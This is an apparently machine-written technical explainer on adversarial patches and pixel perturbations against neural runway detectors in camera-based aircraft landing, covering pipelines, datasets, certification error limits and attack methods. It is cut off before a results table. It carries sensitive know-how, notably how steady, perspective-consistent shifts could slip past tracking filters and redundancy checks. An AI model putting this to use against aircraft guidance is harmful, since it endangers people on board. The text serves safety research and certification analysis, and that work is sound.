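# Adversarial patches and altered ground markings against neural runway detection

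## How a camera and a neural network find a runway

Vision-based landing guides an aircraft to a runway with an onboard camera. Software locates the runway in the camera's image and calculates the aircraft's position from the runway's apparent shape and position. Most current designs locate the runway with a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from example images rather than following hand-written rules. A well-known weakness of such networks is that a small, carefully computed change to an image can produce a badly wrong output. Some of these changes still work when printed or painted on a real surface. Researchers have therefore begun testing whether altered pixels, printed patterns, false markings or light could make a landing system lose the runway or put it in the wrong place. Such an error matters only if it is larger than an approach can tolerate.

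Airliners today mostly find the runway by radio. According to Inside GNSS's *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications*, approach guidance traditionally comes either from the Instrument Landing System (ILS), which sends radio beams from antennas beside the runway, or from satellite navigation with correction signals. These aids are expensive for airports, and interference can disrupt them. A camera needs no equipment on the ground, but the runway must be visually recognizable.

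### One image through the pipeline

The Swiss company Daedalean built a visual landing system for small aircraft and studied it with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) between September 2020 and September 2021. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021) describes the system in unusual detail, and later researchers have copied the system's general layout.

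A camera under the wing takes six 12-megapixel images a second. The first network, the runway detector, searches each full image and returns a bounding box, the upright rectangle around a runway, with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Ordinary software then links the boxes from successive images into a track. It starts a track only after the detector has found an object several times, and it extrapolates the track if the detector misses the object in a few images.

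A frame may contain several candidate runways. In Daedalean's design, the pilot or the flight plan picks one, and the software matches it to a runway database. The pipeline in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) uses a simpler rule and keeps the candidate with the highest confidence, provided the score clears a cut-off. Under that rule, a false runway that outscores the real one can be selected even if the real one is also detected.

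The software next crops the frame around the runway. Daedalean's version expands the box to three times its size and rescales the result to 128 × 128 pixels, so that a second, smaller network can focus on the runway's shape. In *Vision-based Landing Guidance through Tracking and Orientation Estimation*, Ferreira, Pinto and colleagues trained the same corner-finding network on full images and on crops, and cropping raised its score on a standard accuracy measure (mAP@50, defined below) from 95.6% to 98.5%. But every later step depends on the first box, so if that box is drawn around a field, the second network receives a picture of a field. Balduzzi and colleagues designed a check for crops unlike the training images, but had not finished it in time for the flight tests.

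In many designs the second network returns corner keypoints, the image positions of the runway's four corners. The aircraft's pose, meaning its position and orientation relative to the runway, then follows from a calculation called perspective-n-point, or PnP. The software knows the real-world coordinates of each corner and the optical properties of the camera. For any pose it can work out where the corners ought to appear in the image, and it searches for the pose that fits best:

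$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_{k} \lVert p_k - \pi(X_k, \beta) \rVert^2$$

Here $p_k$ is the pixel position the network predicts for corner $k$, $X_k$ is that corner's real position, and $\pi$ projects $X_k$ into the image of a camera at pose $\beta$. A pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation, and four corners supply eight pixel coordinates. The version in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) also uses the network's uncertainty for each corner, giving less weight to more uncertain corners and carrying the uncertainty through to the final pose.

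Errors of a few pixels in the runway corners can cause large errors in PnP's position estimate. Ferreira and colleagues tested PnP on four sets of about 30 synthetic images covering two runways. With the true corners, the average error in distance to the runway was 0.03 to 0.07 nautical miles. With the network's corners, and without any attack, it was 0.25 to 0.52 nautical miles, or roughly 460 to 960 metres. Their pipeline had no filter to smooth the results, and the estimates generally improved closer to the runway.

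Balduzzi and colleagues avoided relying on corners alone because trees or weather can hide a corner. The calculated altitude also depends on the angle between the runway's two sides, so a small corner error becomes a large altitude error. Their second network instead returns the two coordinates of the vanishing point, where the runway's sides would meet if extended, plus three angles and one pixel distance that fix the rest of the outline. A formula turns these six numbers into a pose. It needs the runway's width from a database, because a single camera cannot distinguish a narrow runway nearby from a wide one far off. On one test approach the stored width was slightly wrong, and the system underestimated its distance and altitude.

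The last stage of estimation is a Kalman filter. It predicts the aircraft's next pose from a motion model, then moves that prediction towards the new measurement. The correction is larger when the measurement's stated uncertainty is smaller. Daedalean's filter uses only images, while the system in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) combines the camera's estimate with data from other sensors.

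Filtering and tracking deal well with random mistakes. Suppose the detector misses the runway in one frame out of ten. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate that a five-minute track then has a 1.6% chance of interruption if the software tolerates five missed frames, and about one in six million if it tolerates ten. But the calculation assumes that mistakes in different frames are independent. A pattern painted on the ground is there in every frame, and averaging doesn't remove an error that is in the same direction each time. Even without an attack, errors from Daedalean's second network stayed correlated for around three seconds, or some 18 frames.

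The system outputs the aircraft's position and its sideways and vertical deviation from the intended descent path, much as an ILS receiver would. A pilot can follow these on a display, or an autopilot can turn them into steering commands. The design covers daytime approaches in good visibility, from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles out, on hard runways with clearly visible markings.

On 31 March 2021 the team flew the system in Florida with FAA staff on board. On the first approach, its output stayed within 0.3° of the GPS track for most of the approach. On two other approaches, a parallel runway came into view first, and the system failed to lock on to the right one and gave no guidance. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges, which had roughly the outline of a runway with two ends.

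### Other designs

Some networks use segmentation: they label every pixel as runway or not, or pick out individual markings, and other software fits lines to the result. An attack on one of these has to distort the runway's outline, not just move a box. Other systems replace repeated detection with tracking. Ferreira and colleagues run a detector only on the first frame, and a tracking network then follows the runway from image to image. Moving the first box diagonally by 75 pixels, the average corner-to-corner length of the starting boxes, barely changed the tracker's success score (79.8% against 80.1%), but moving it by 150 pixels cut the score to 31.1%. A large enough error in the first frame can therefore spoil tracking for the rest of the approach.

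A third group skips explicit geometry. The network takes the crop and directly outputs numbers such as distance, sideways offset and descent angle. This approach, called direct regression of pose, removes one way to catch errors. In Daedalean's design, a pilot can look at the runway outline drawn over the camera image, and if the outline fits and the database is right, the pose is right too. The pilot can't visually check a bare distance in metres this way.

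### The images behind the research

Daedalean trained its second network on more than 200,000 real images. A trained person took about 20 seconds to label each one, or some 1,100 hours in total, not counting the flights to collect the images. The company has published neither the images nor the networks, so outside researchers mostly use public datasets, which are nearly all synthetic.

The best-known dataset is LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), which first appeared in 2023. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2025) explain in *LARD* that in-flight images are hard to obtain, especially with a record of the aircraft's position. They therefore used Google Earth Studio, which renders views of the Earth from satellite imagery. After someone marks a runway's four corners once, the software can generate any number of views with the corners already labelled. The team added 103 frames from real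 landing videos and labelled them by hand.

The original LARD dataset used an approach cone, a set of allowed distances, angles and aircraft attitudes, to define the plausible views from a landing aircraft. It covered only single-runway cases, although airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial traffic. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) revised the cone and added more image sources and airports with several runways.

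| | LARD | LARD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Image sources | Google Earth Studio; landing videos | Google Earth Studio, Bing Maps, ArcGIS, X-Plane, Flight Simulator |
| Synthetic images | 14,433 for training, 2,212 for testing | about 110,000 |
| Real images | 103, for testing | none |
| Airports | 16 in training, 40 in the synthetic test set | 260 |
| Distance | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the aiming point | 280 m to 6 km from the runway's near end |
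| Sideways angle | up to 4° either side | up to 3° either side |
| Descent angle | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Roll | up to 10° | up to 30° far out, 10° close in |

Both datasets are limited to clear daylight. The videos that supplied LARD's real frames also came with no record of the camera's properties or the aircraft's position. A researcher can therefore measure how many pixels an attack shifts the detected runway in those frames, but has no true aircraft position against which to check the error in metres.

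A detector can depend heavily on the look of its training images. Bougacha and colleagues trained a separate detector on each of the five image sources, and the one trained only on images from X-Plane, a flight simulator, did well on X-Plane images and poorly on the rest. An attack that works on one renderer's images may also fail on images from another renderer or a real camera, so it needs to be tested on those too.

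### Scoring a detection

The usual way to compare a detector's box with the true one is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, a runway's true box might be 100 pixels wide and 40 high, and the detector might return a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes then share 80 × 40 = 3,200 pixels and together cover 4,800, so the IoU is 0.67.

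mAP@50 counts a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, so this one passes. A box 30 pixels off would also pass, with an IoU of 0.54, but one 40 pixels off would fail, with 0.43. To calculate the score, an evaluator sorts all the boxes in a test by confidence, works down the list, and records the fraction of boxes so far that are correct each time a new runway is found. If a test contains two runways, the detector might return the correct box above, then a box around a taxiway, then a correct box on the second runway. The fraction is 1 out of 1 at the first runway and 2 out of 3 at the second, and the average of 1 and 0.67 gives a mAP@50 of about 0.83.

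A detector can therefore score high on mAP@50 even if its boxes are imprecise. One detector that Bougacha and colleagues trained scored 0.967 at the 0.5 cut-off but only 0.812 when a box had to reach an IoU of 0.75. In the example, the detector could place the box almost a third of its width to one side without lowering its mAP@50. Whether a landing could tolerate the same shift depends on the distance and on how pixels convert to metres.

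### Ways to attack a detector

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, computed to make a network err. Training a network involves calculating how its error would change if each internal weight changed slightly. An attacker can run the same calculation on the pixels, nudge each one in the direction that increases the error, and repeat. A perturbation budget limits the size of the change. A typical budget lets no pixel change by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps, which people can hardly see.

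An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, confined to one area, that can have any colours. The attacker computes it over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions so that one design works in all of them, and can then print or paint it.

The calculation is simplest in a white-box attack, where the attacker has the network's complete internals. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the network's outputs. The attacker can query the network repeatedly and keep the changes that help, or attack a similar network and hope the result carries over. Bougacha and colleagues have released their trained detectors, so anyone can mount a white-box attack on those. Daedalean's networks are private, so an outsider would have to use a black-box attack. Success against an open research model is therefore limited evidence that an attack would work on a commercial product.

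Altering pixels after the camera has captured them requires access to the camera's data link or the onboard computer, and an intruder with that access might have easier ways to cause harm. Altering the scene requires only access to the ground, or a line of sight for a light source, but the pattern must still affect the network after being photographed and processed. From a 3° descent path, a square painted flat on the ground appears about 19 times wider than it is tall. Haze, exposure and sensor noise degrade the pattern further, and then the software shrinks the image. If Daedalean's crop triples each side of the box, the whole runway spans only about 43 of the 128 pixels, and a patch beside it spans far fewer.

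### Lost and shifted detections

An attack can make a runway detector stop detecting the runway (a lost detection) or detect it in the wrong place (a shifted detection). Published attack success rates often don't separate the two, because each study sets its own criterion for success, and a fall in mAP@50 can come from either.

The difference matters greatly for safety. Balduzzi and colleagues rated the possible failures of Daedalean's system by their consequences. With a pilot in charge, losing the guidance is minor because the pilot can land by eye, but undetected wrong guidance is major. Without a pilot, a loss that the aircraft's other systems detect is still minor, because they can switch to another landing method or abandon the approach. An undetected loss is hazardous, and undetected wrong guidance is catastrophic because the aircraft could fly into the ground. The team included the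 pilotless case only as an illustration, but the order of severity is hard to dispute.

Shifted detections can also be harder to catch. A lost runway leaves a gap in the data, and a box that jumps across the image starts a new track, but a box that shifts slightly and steadily may join the existing track. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a check used in satellite receivers that compares redundant measurements and rejects those that disagree. The four runway corners give eight coordinates to solve for six unknowns, which leaves some redundancy, so a single misplaced corner will often stand out. But if all four corners move together, as they would if the aircraft were a little to the left, their coordinates stay consistent and the check does not reject them.

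### Where the technology stands

Vision landing is still mainly in research and trials. Airbus (2026) planned to demonstrate its Vision Landing application at a Paris trade fair in June 2026, and described the technology as "far from commercial certification". The company has worked on it since 2018 through several test projects. The current one, Optimate, is due to end with an automated gate-to-gate flight on an A350 test aircraft. Airbus wants the camera to provide an additional, independent source of position, partly to bring automatic landing to airports without ILS.

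Daedalean was still developing landing guidance in 2025, according to Vertical, and a photograph in Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* shows it being tested in an Eclipse jet. The company's system for detecting other aircraft was closer to approval, and AIN (2025) reported that Daedalean expected US and European certification for it by the end of 2025. Dubois likewise expected the first European approvals for cockpit AI to go to runway-overrun warnings and then traffic detection. AOPA reported that Destinus, which agreed in 2025 to buy Daedalean, plans to put the technology into unmanned aircraft. That would bring it closer to use without a pilot, where unnoticed wrong guidance is most dangerous.

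Each of these designs can use other sensors alongside the camera. Daedalean's Florida prototype used GPS to help select the runway at the start, and the full design compares a rough position from satellite and inertial sensors with the system's operating limits. Comparing the camera's detection with data from a working ILS or GPS receiver could reveal a shift larger than the receiver's own error. However, *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* presents vision as the backup for when GPS or ILS is degraded or unavailable, and in those conditions the comparison would be less reliable or impossible.

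## How much guidance error an approach can tolerate

Regulators have long limited how much error radio and satellite guidance may have during an approach, and the same limits can serve as a benchmark for camera guidance. These limits are set in metres, degrees and seconds, while attack studies mostly report pixels, box overlaps or detection scores, so comparing the two takes some geometry.

### Accuracy, integrity, continuity and availability

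The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, publishes worldwide limits for landing aids in *Annex 10 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2018), which contains four kinds of requirement. Accuracy is the error that a properly working system stays within 95% of the time. Integrity is the trust a user can place in the guidance, and it includes a timely warning when the guidance is unfit to use. Continuity is the ability to work through the approach without an unplanned interruption. Availability is the share of time the system offers reliable guidance.

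Integrity is measured against an alert limit, which is the largest position error that still allows a safe operation, and a time to alert, which is how long the system may take to give a warning once the error passes that limit. For a satellite-guided Category I approach, the chance of passing the limit without a warning may be at most 2 × 10⁻⁷, or one approach in five million. The chance of losing guidance may be at most 8 × 10⁻⁶ in any 15 seconds, or one such period in 125,000.

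If the software flags a lost detection, the guidance stops, which is a failure of continuity, and the pilot usually goes around. ICAO treats a go-around as a normal operation in Category I, because a pilot who reaches the decision height without seeing the runway has to make one. If a detection shifts and the software doesn't flag it, the system keeps supplying a position, and an error larger than the alert limit is a failure of integrity.

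Losing guidance is more serious near the ground. *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, an FAA circular on low-visibility operations, requires landing systems held to the strictest standard to keep working after any single fault. Below 200 feet (60 m), a total loss must be extremely remote even if the system announces it. An unannounced total loss must be extremely improbable, which is a stricter class.

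The time to alert in Category I is 6 seconds. In that time, an aircraft flying at 70 metres per second covers 420 m and descends 22 m, and a camera taking six images a second, like Daedalean's, records 36. A single image with a badly shifted runway is therefore not yet an integrity failure; the error has to get through the tracker and the filter and last for several seconds.

These probabilities describe random faults averaged over many approaches, but a pattern on the ground, if it works, may work on every approach to that runway in similar light. ICAO advises against flying an approach whose own integrity risk is known to exceed the requirement, but nobody can follow that advice if they haven't noticed the pattern. A pattern that reliably causes lost detections would also reduce availability. The FAA expects at least 95% of approaches that reach 500 feet to end in a successful landing,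 and a camera system that loses the same runway every time would fall short of that figure there.

### Limits on the guidance

The table gives ICAO's limits for satellite guidance. The two APV rows are approaches with vertical guidance that fall short of Category I.

| Approach | Horizontal accuracy (95%) | Vertical accuracy (95%) | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit | Time to alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
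| Non-precision | 220 m | none | 556 m | none | 10 s |
| APV-I | 16 m | 20 m | 40 m | 50 m | 10 s |
| APV-II | 16 m | 8 m | 40 m | 20 m | 6 s |
| Category I | 16 m | 4 to 6 m | 40 m | 10 to 35 m | 6 s |

In Category I, the crew can descend on instruments to about 60 m above the runway before they must see it. Category II lowers that height to about 30 m, and Category III goes lower still, usually with an automatic landing. For Categories II and III, ICAO requires satellite guidance to meet the same position accuracy figures as Category I, plus tighter requirements on the satellite ranging signals. The manufacturer must then show that the aircraft lands well enough with that guidance.

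The Category I vertical alert limit ranges from 10 m to 35 m. ICAO derived the 10 m figure from the performance of ILS monitors at a height of 60 m. The 35 m figure comes from a check that an aircraft with a constant error of that size would still clear obstacles, provided that a barometric altimeter independently shows the crew when they reach the decision height. A system may use a limit above 10 m only after a system-specific safety analysis, and ICAO expects such systems not to produce sustained errors as large as 35 m. A pattern on the ground could produce a sustained error, so 10 m is the fairer limit for judging an attack.

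ICAO also describes how vertical errors affect a Category I landing. With an error of up to 4 m, the guidance is equivalent to ILS. Between 4 and 10 m, the crew can expect either a safe landing or a go-around. Between 10 and 15 m, the touchdown may be worse and the crew's workload may rise, and beyond 15 m the safety margin can shrink significantly. ICAO warns that pilots may not recognize a vertical error as they switch from instruments to looking outside. Seeing the runway may therefore not reveal a shifted detection to the pilot.

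ILS has separate limits for its two beams, the localizer for sideways guidance and the glide path for vertical guidance. If either beam drifts too far for too long, a ground monitor must shut it off or remove its guidance signal.

| ILS requirement | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localizer alignment at the threshold | within 10.5 m | within 7.5 m | within 3 m |
| Localizer shift that triggers the monitor | 10.5 m | 7.5 m | 6 m |
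| Longest time outside localizer limits | 10 s | 5 s | 2 s |
| Alignment of a 3° glide path | within 0.225° | within 0.225° | within 0.12° |
| Glide path shift that triggers the monitor | 0.225° low or 0.30° high | same | same |
| Longest time outside glide path limits | 6 s | 2 s | 2 s |

One nautical mile from where the glide path meets the runway, the glide path's monitor limits are about 7 m below and 10 m above the path. ICAO also grades localizers by how reliably they avoid sending false guidance. The two highest grades allow a 0.5 × 10⁻⁹ chance of false guidance per landing, or one in two billion.

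### Limits at touchdown

An automatic landing also has to end in the right place. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, sets the European limits in *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022), and the FAA's are nearly identical. The first column of probabilities applies when wind, weight and other conditions vary as expected, and the second applies when one of them is at its worst value.

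| Touchdown outcome | Expected conditions | One condition at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 60 m past the threshold | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Too far down the runway | 10⁻⁶ (beyond 823 m) | 10⁻⁵ (beyond 914 m) |
| Outer wheels more than 21 m from the centreline of a 45 m runway | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Load above the structural limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches first | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

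Manufacturers show compliance mostly by simulation, which they typically check against about 100 real landings. The FAA also requires the chance of missing the touchdown area to stay below 10⁻⁵ for any error that an undetected fault in satellite guidance could cause. The analysis may treat that error as constant throughout the approach and landing, because that is the worst case. An attack using a fixed pattern could plausibly cause the same kind of constant error in a vision system.

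The sideways limit leaves little room for a steady guidance error. If an aircraft's outer wheels are 5 m from its own centreline, it can touch down at most 16 m off the runway centreline, and that 16 m must also cover wind and steering errors. A steady guidance error of 15 m would use up nearly all of it, although such an error is well inside the 40 m horizontal alert limit for Category I. The alert limit assumes a pilot who can see the runway and correct the path before landing.

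Height errors also shift the point where the approach path meets the ground. On a 3° path, 1 m of height corresponds to 19 m along the ground. A standard glide path crosses the threshold at 15 m and would meet the runway 286 m further on. If the system constantly overestimated the aircraft's height by 12 m, the path would meet the runway just short of the 60 m mark. If it overestimated by 20 m, the path would reach the ground 95 m before the runway. These figures leave out the flare, the final pitch-up before touchdown, and any warning from a radio altimeter.

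The FAA also limits how far an aircraft may stray from the indicated path, but a shifted detection moves that path. An autopilot can follow the false path and show no deviation, so accurate tracking is not evidence of correct guidance.

### No separate limits for cameras yet

None of these documents sets accuracy or alert limits for a neural network that calculates position from camera images. The FAA tailored its landing criteria to ILS and to satellite guidance with a ground station at the airport. It mentions using a vision system to sense the runway's surface, lights or markings only as another method an applicant might show to be feasible. But its basic criteria don't depend on the technology, so the touchdown limits are a reasonable guide to what a camera-based automatic landing would have to achieve.

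European rules are similar. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.101 Applicability* (2022) defines an automatic landing system broadly enough to include all its sensors, but describes the guidance in terms of ILS, a microwave equivalent and satellite systems. According to a notice on Polit-X, EASA's all-weather rules also cover enhanced and synthetic vision, but those systems mainly show the pilot a picture, which is a different task from calculating a position.

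Work on standards has begun. AVweb (2022) reported that the FAA's study with Daedalean aimed partly to inform future certification policy for machine learning. For remotely piloted aircraft, EUROCAE's *Minimum Aviation Systems Performance Standard for RPAS Automatic Take-off and Landing* (2021) gives minimum requirements for systems that land without visual help from the remote pilot.

No error limits exist yet for camera-based guidance, so the limits for radio and satellite guidance are the best available standard, though an imperfect one. Regulators wrote the Category II and III limits for landings in poor visibility, while Daedalean's prototype works in daylight with the runway in plain view. Those limits are stricter than the prototype needs while a pilot is watching, but the case for applying them is much stronger for an aircraft with no pilot on board.

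### From pixels to metres

An example connects these limits to camera images. An aircraft is 1 nautical mile (1,852 m) from the runway threshold and 97 m above the runway, on a 3° path that meets the ground at the threshold. The runway is 45 m wide and 3,000 m long. The camera looks level along the centreline, has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, and its attitude (pointing direction and tilt) is known exactly.

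An object of width $W$ at distance $Z$ then spans

$$w = \frac{fW}{Z}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the focal length. The runway's near edge spans 2,000 × 45 / 1,852, or about 49 pixels. One pixel at that distance covers 1,852 / 2,000, or about 0.93 m. If the detected near edge is one pixel too far left or right, the calculated position is therefore about 0.93 m off sideways. A one-pixel vertical shift puts the height wrong by the same amount.

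Distance is much more sensitive. Software can calculate it from the runway's known width as $Z = fW/w$, and a small width error $\Delta w$ changes the answer by

$$|\Delta Z| \approx \frac{Z}{w}\,|\Delta w| = \frac{Z^2}{fW}\,|\Delta w|.$$

Here a one-pixel error in width causes a distance error of about 38 m, roughly 40 times the effect of a one-pixel shift. Distance errors matter less on a shallow path. If the software calculates height from distance and a 3° angle, a 38 m distance error causes a height error of only 2 m.

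The same conversion can be applied to errors that occur without an attack. With network-detected corners, Ferreira and colleagues' smallest average distance error was about 460 m. If height were derived from distance in this way, the height error would be 24 m, which exceeds the strict alert limit. Balduzzi and colleagues stayed within 0.3°, or about 10 m at 1 nautical mile, for most of their first test approach. An attack study therefore needs to report the error on clean images as well, so that readers can tell how much of the total came from the attack.

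The focal length matters just as much. Bougacha and colleagues render LARD 2.0 images at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels with a 60° field of view, which gives a focal length of about 887 pixels. At 1 nautical mile, each pixel covers 2.1 m, and a one-pixel width error changes the estimated distance by 86 m. A ten-pixel shift corresponds to 9 m in the example camera and 21 m in theirs.

### Why mAP@50 does not measure guidance error

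In the example image, the near edge of the runway lies 105 pixels below the horizon and the far edge 40 pixels below it. The true bounding box is therefore about 49 pixels wide and 65 high. Suppose a detector returns a box of the right size, shifted sideways by a third of its width. The two boxes share two thirds of a box and together cover four thirds, so

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{1-\tfrac{1}{3}}{1+\tfrac{1}{3}} = 0.5.$$

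Shifting the predicted box sideways by 16 pixels, a third of its width, gives an IoU of 0.5, which is just enough for mAP@50 to count the detection as correct. If the software read the aircraft's position directly from this box, the shift would put the aircraft about 15 m to one side. Shifting the box vertically by a third of its height also gives an IoU of 0.5, but the error is then about 22 pixels, or 20 m of height.

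A height error of 20 m is twice the strict Category I alert limit. The 15 m sideways error is within the satellite alert limit of 40 m, but ILS limits are stricter. They are specified at the threshold and widen with distance from the localizer antenna. If the antenna is 300 m beyond the far end of the example runway, the monitor limits at the aircraft's position are about 16 m in Category I, 12 m in Category II and 9 m in Category III. The error would be just within the Category I limit but would exceed the other two.

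Requiring a higher IoU narrows the permitted shift:

| IoU cut-off | Largest shift, as a share of the box | Sideways error | Height error at 1 nautical mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 15 m | 20 m |
| 0.75 | 1/7 | 6.4 m | 8.6 m |
| 0.9 | 1/19 | 2.4 m | 3.2 m |

But even a strict cut-off doesn't make mAP a measure of guidance error, because a box can also fail the test without causing a guidance error. A box with the right centre but sides 1.5 times the correct length has an IoU of 0.44, so mAP@50 counts it as wrong. A system that uses only the box's centre to find its direction from the runway would still get the right direction.

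The link is even looser in designs where the box only sets the crop for a second network. If the crop is three times as wide as the box, the whole runway stays inside it until the box is a full box-width off to one side. At that point the IoU is zero, but the second network could still find all four corners correctly. Conversely, a perfect box doesn't protect against an attack that misleads the second network.

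The score also doesn't measure how errors change over time. A detector whose boxes jump 15 m left and right at random can have the same mAP@50 as one whose boxes are always 15 m to the left, although a filter reduces only the random error. To compare an attack with the limits above, a study has to convert the detection error into a position error in metres over a sequence of images, and report separately how often the system gave no position.

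### When corners supply the position

The error in a position estimated from the runway corners depends on how the four corner errors relate to each other. In the example, the far corners are 4,852 m away, so moving the aircraft 1 m sideways shifts the near corners by 1.1 pixels in the image and the far corners by only 0.4. If an attack shifts all four corners by one pixel to the same side, no sideways movement of the aircraft matches that exactly. With the camera's attitude fixed, the best fit puts the aircraft about 1.1 m off and leaves the far corners half a pixel out of place.

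The mismatch grows with the shift. With a 16-pixel shift, the far corners are nearly 9 pixels from where they should be given the calculated position, which a consistency check could detect. A shift that matched the perspective of a real sideways movement would leave no such mismatch.

When position is calculated from a box, attitude errors add directly to the position error. An error of 0.5° in the camera's assumed direction shifts the calculated position by 16 m at 1 nautical mile, as much as the shifted box does. When position is calculated from corners, PnP can solve for attitude as well. A uniform one-pixel shift is then interpreted as a 0.03° turn of the camera, and the position hardly changes. An inertial sensor could reveal a large false turn, but a 16-pixel shift corresponds to less than half a degree, so the sensor and camera mounting would have to be well aligned to detect it.

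Solving for attitude makes the position estimate more sensitive to other errors. If only the two near corners shift one pixel sideways, the position error is 0.8 m with attitude fixed and 1.5 m with attitude free. If one near corner moves up a pixel and the other moves down, the runway's edge appears tilted. PnP fits this as a roll of about 2° and shifts the estimated aircraft position 3.5 m sideways to fit the other measurements. Average pixel error alone therefore doesn't determine the guidance error, even with the same camera and distance.

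### Closer to the runway

The next table repeats the example at other distances. The first and last distances are the limits of the LARD 2.0 approach cone, and 556 m is where Daedalean's prototype stops giving guidance.

| Distance to threshold | Width of near edge | One-pixel shift | One-pixel width error | Box shifted vertically by a third of its height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 m | 15 pixels | 3.0 m | 400 m | 35 m |
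| 1,852 m | 49 pixels | 0.93 m | 38 m | 20 m |
| 556 m | 162 pixels | 0.28 m | 3.4 m | 8 m |
| 280 m | 321 pixels | 0.14 m | 0.9 m | 4.5 m |

An error of a fixed number of pixels becomes less harmful as the aircraft approaches, but an error that scales with the runway's width or is tied to something on the ground does not. A box that is off sideways by a third of its width is off by 15 m at any distance, because the runway is 45 m wide. If a network detects a line 15 m to one side as the runway's edge, the error grows from 16 pixels at 1 nautical mile to 54 pixels at 556 m but stays 15 m on the ground, while the aircraft has less height and time left to correct it.

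Rescaling the crop removes much of the benefit of getting closer. If the crop is always three runway widths across and 128 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 1.05 m at the runway's near edge, whether the aircraft is 2 km or 300 m away. The second network can estimate positions to a fraction of a pixel, but a one-pixel error in its output means a sideways error of about a metre throughout the approach.

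## Digital attacks on runway images

A digital attack changes pixel values after the camera captures an image and before the network processes it. The attacker can set every pixel exactly and doesn't have to account for paint, lighting or viewing angle, so digital experiments test a runway detector under the best conditions for an attacker. Most of these experiments report the damage as a fall in mAP@50, and a few report errors in the aircraft's estimated pose.

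### How an attacker computes the change

To a network, an image is a list of numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness), one for each colour of each pixel. In a white-box attack on a detector $D$, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ to the image $x$ that makes some measure of error, $\mathcal{L}$, as large as possible within the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$:

$$\delta^\star \in \arg\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(D(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

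$y$ is the correct answer, and the values of $x+\delta$ must stay between 0 and 1. The subscript $p$ determines how to measure the size of the change. With $p = \infty$, the size is the largest change to any single value, as in the budget of 8 brightness steps described earlier. With $p = 2$, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0, the attacker could change one value from 0 to 1, four values by 0.5 each, or all three million values in a large image by about 0.0006 each.

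No practical method solves this exactly for a large network, so attackers follow the gradient, which shows how the error responds to a small change in each value. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, set out the standard methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step that moves every value up or down by the full budget:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x \mathcal{L}$$

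Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recalculates the gradient after each one:

$$x_{i+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_i + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x_i)\big)$$

If a step takes the image outside the budget, the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ returns it to the nearest point within the budget. With an $\ell_2$ budget, PGD steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, so the pixel values that most affect the loss change the most.

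### Choosing the kind of mistake

A detector proposes many candidate boxes, each with a position, a size and a confidence score, then discards the low-confidence and overlapping ones. The attacker chooses $\mathcal{L}$ according to which of these outputs they want to corrupt.

| Attack | What the attacker pursues | Likely result on a runway image |
|---|---|---|
| Class attack | Wrong class scores | Runway scored as background, or background as runway |
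| Box attack | Wrong box position and size | Shifted or resized box |
| Fabrication | The largest possible departure from the detector's original answer | Many false runways |
| Vanishing | An empty list of detections | Lost detection |

The last two come from *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which also describes a mislabelling attack that keeps the box but changes the label, for example from "stop sign" to "umbrella". That attack doesn't apply to a detector whose only class is "runway", because there is no other label to assign.

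Chow and colleagues tested their attacks on everyday photographs, changing each pixel value by at most about 8 brightness steps. The vanishing attack, which removes detection boxes, cut the mAP of YOLOv3, a widely used detector, from 83.4% to 0.3%. The fabrication attack, which adds many false boxes, had almost the same effect on the score, cutting it to 1.4%.

### Results on LARD

Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, ran these attacks on runway images. They trained a common detector, the Single Shot MultiBox Detector (SSD), on about 57,000 LARD images at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. Attacking images of this size takes a lot of computation, so they attacked 1,000 of the 52,000 test images, chosen at random. Every attack was white-box, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0. The class and box attacks used 40 PGD steps, and the others used 50.

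The team also built a detector meant to resist such attacks. A network is $L$-Lipschitz if changing its input by some $\ell_2$ length changes its output by at most $L$ times that length. Lébé and colleagues rebuilt nearly all of SSD's layers to be 1-Lipschitz, which keeps a small change from growing as it passes through them. They left the layers that output box coordinates unconstrained, because researchers don't yet know how well constrained networks can predict such numbers. The result, LipSSD, takes about twice as long to train as SSD but runs equally fast. A variant, SLipSSD, loosens the constraint to gain accuracy. The team repeated the experiment with FCOS, another detector design, and a constrained version of it.

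The table shows mAP@50 in percent. The scores without an attack come from the full test set.

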